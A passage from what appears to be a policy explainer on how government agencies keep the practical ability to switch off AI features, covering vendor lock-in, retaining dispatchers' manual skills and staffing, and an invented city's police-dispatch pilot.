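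An agency can realistically threaten to replace a supplier only if it is able to move to another one. The Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in, and encourages them to prefer AI products that work with other companies' systems. An agency that can export its records in a common format has a much better chance of persuading a supplier to add an off switch for a single feature. The right to refuse new features, discussed earlier, is also more useful to an agency that could plausibly change suppliers.

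### Keeping manual skills

A feature can pass the dependency test and still be impossible to switch off because staff can no longer do the work themselves. Dispatchers who have not chosen a car by hand for three years will probably be slow at it, and those hired since may never have learned. The research on reliance that Spatola described is consistent with this, though it did not test manual skills.

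An agency also needs enough skilled staff to take over the work. If software issues *n* orders an hour and a dispatcher needs *t* minutes to handle each one by hand, switching it off adds *n* × *t* minutes of work every hour. For 40 orders at a minute and a half each, that is 60 minutes, or one extra dispatcher at all times. Covering one desk day and night takes about five people. A city that left those five posts empty to save money could not switch the software off safely, even if it had a procedure for doing so.

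An agency that practises by running one shift a month without the feature loses its benefits for that shift. If the feature gets help to people faster, some callers will wait longer during the exercise. Simulated calls avoid this but are less realistic, as the invented city's test copy showed. For dispatch, a reasonable compromise is to train mostly on simulated calls and do the live exercises on quiet shifts with extra staff. A team that uses a summariser for meeting minutes doesn't need exercises.

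The invented city's dispatchers keep their skills during the pilot because they rotate between districts and only the north district uses automatic dispatch. On the first day without it, they take an average of 70 seconds to send a car in the north, about the same as in the rest of the city. The police chief reports this to the council but warns that a 90-day pilot in one district is a poor guide to what dispatchers would remember after five years of using the software everywhere. The chief also asks the council to keep paying for the five posts if it approves permanent use.
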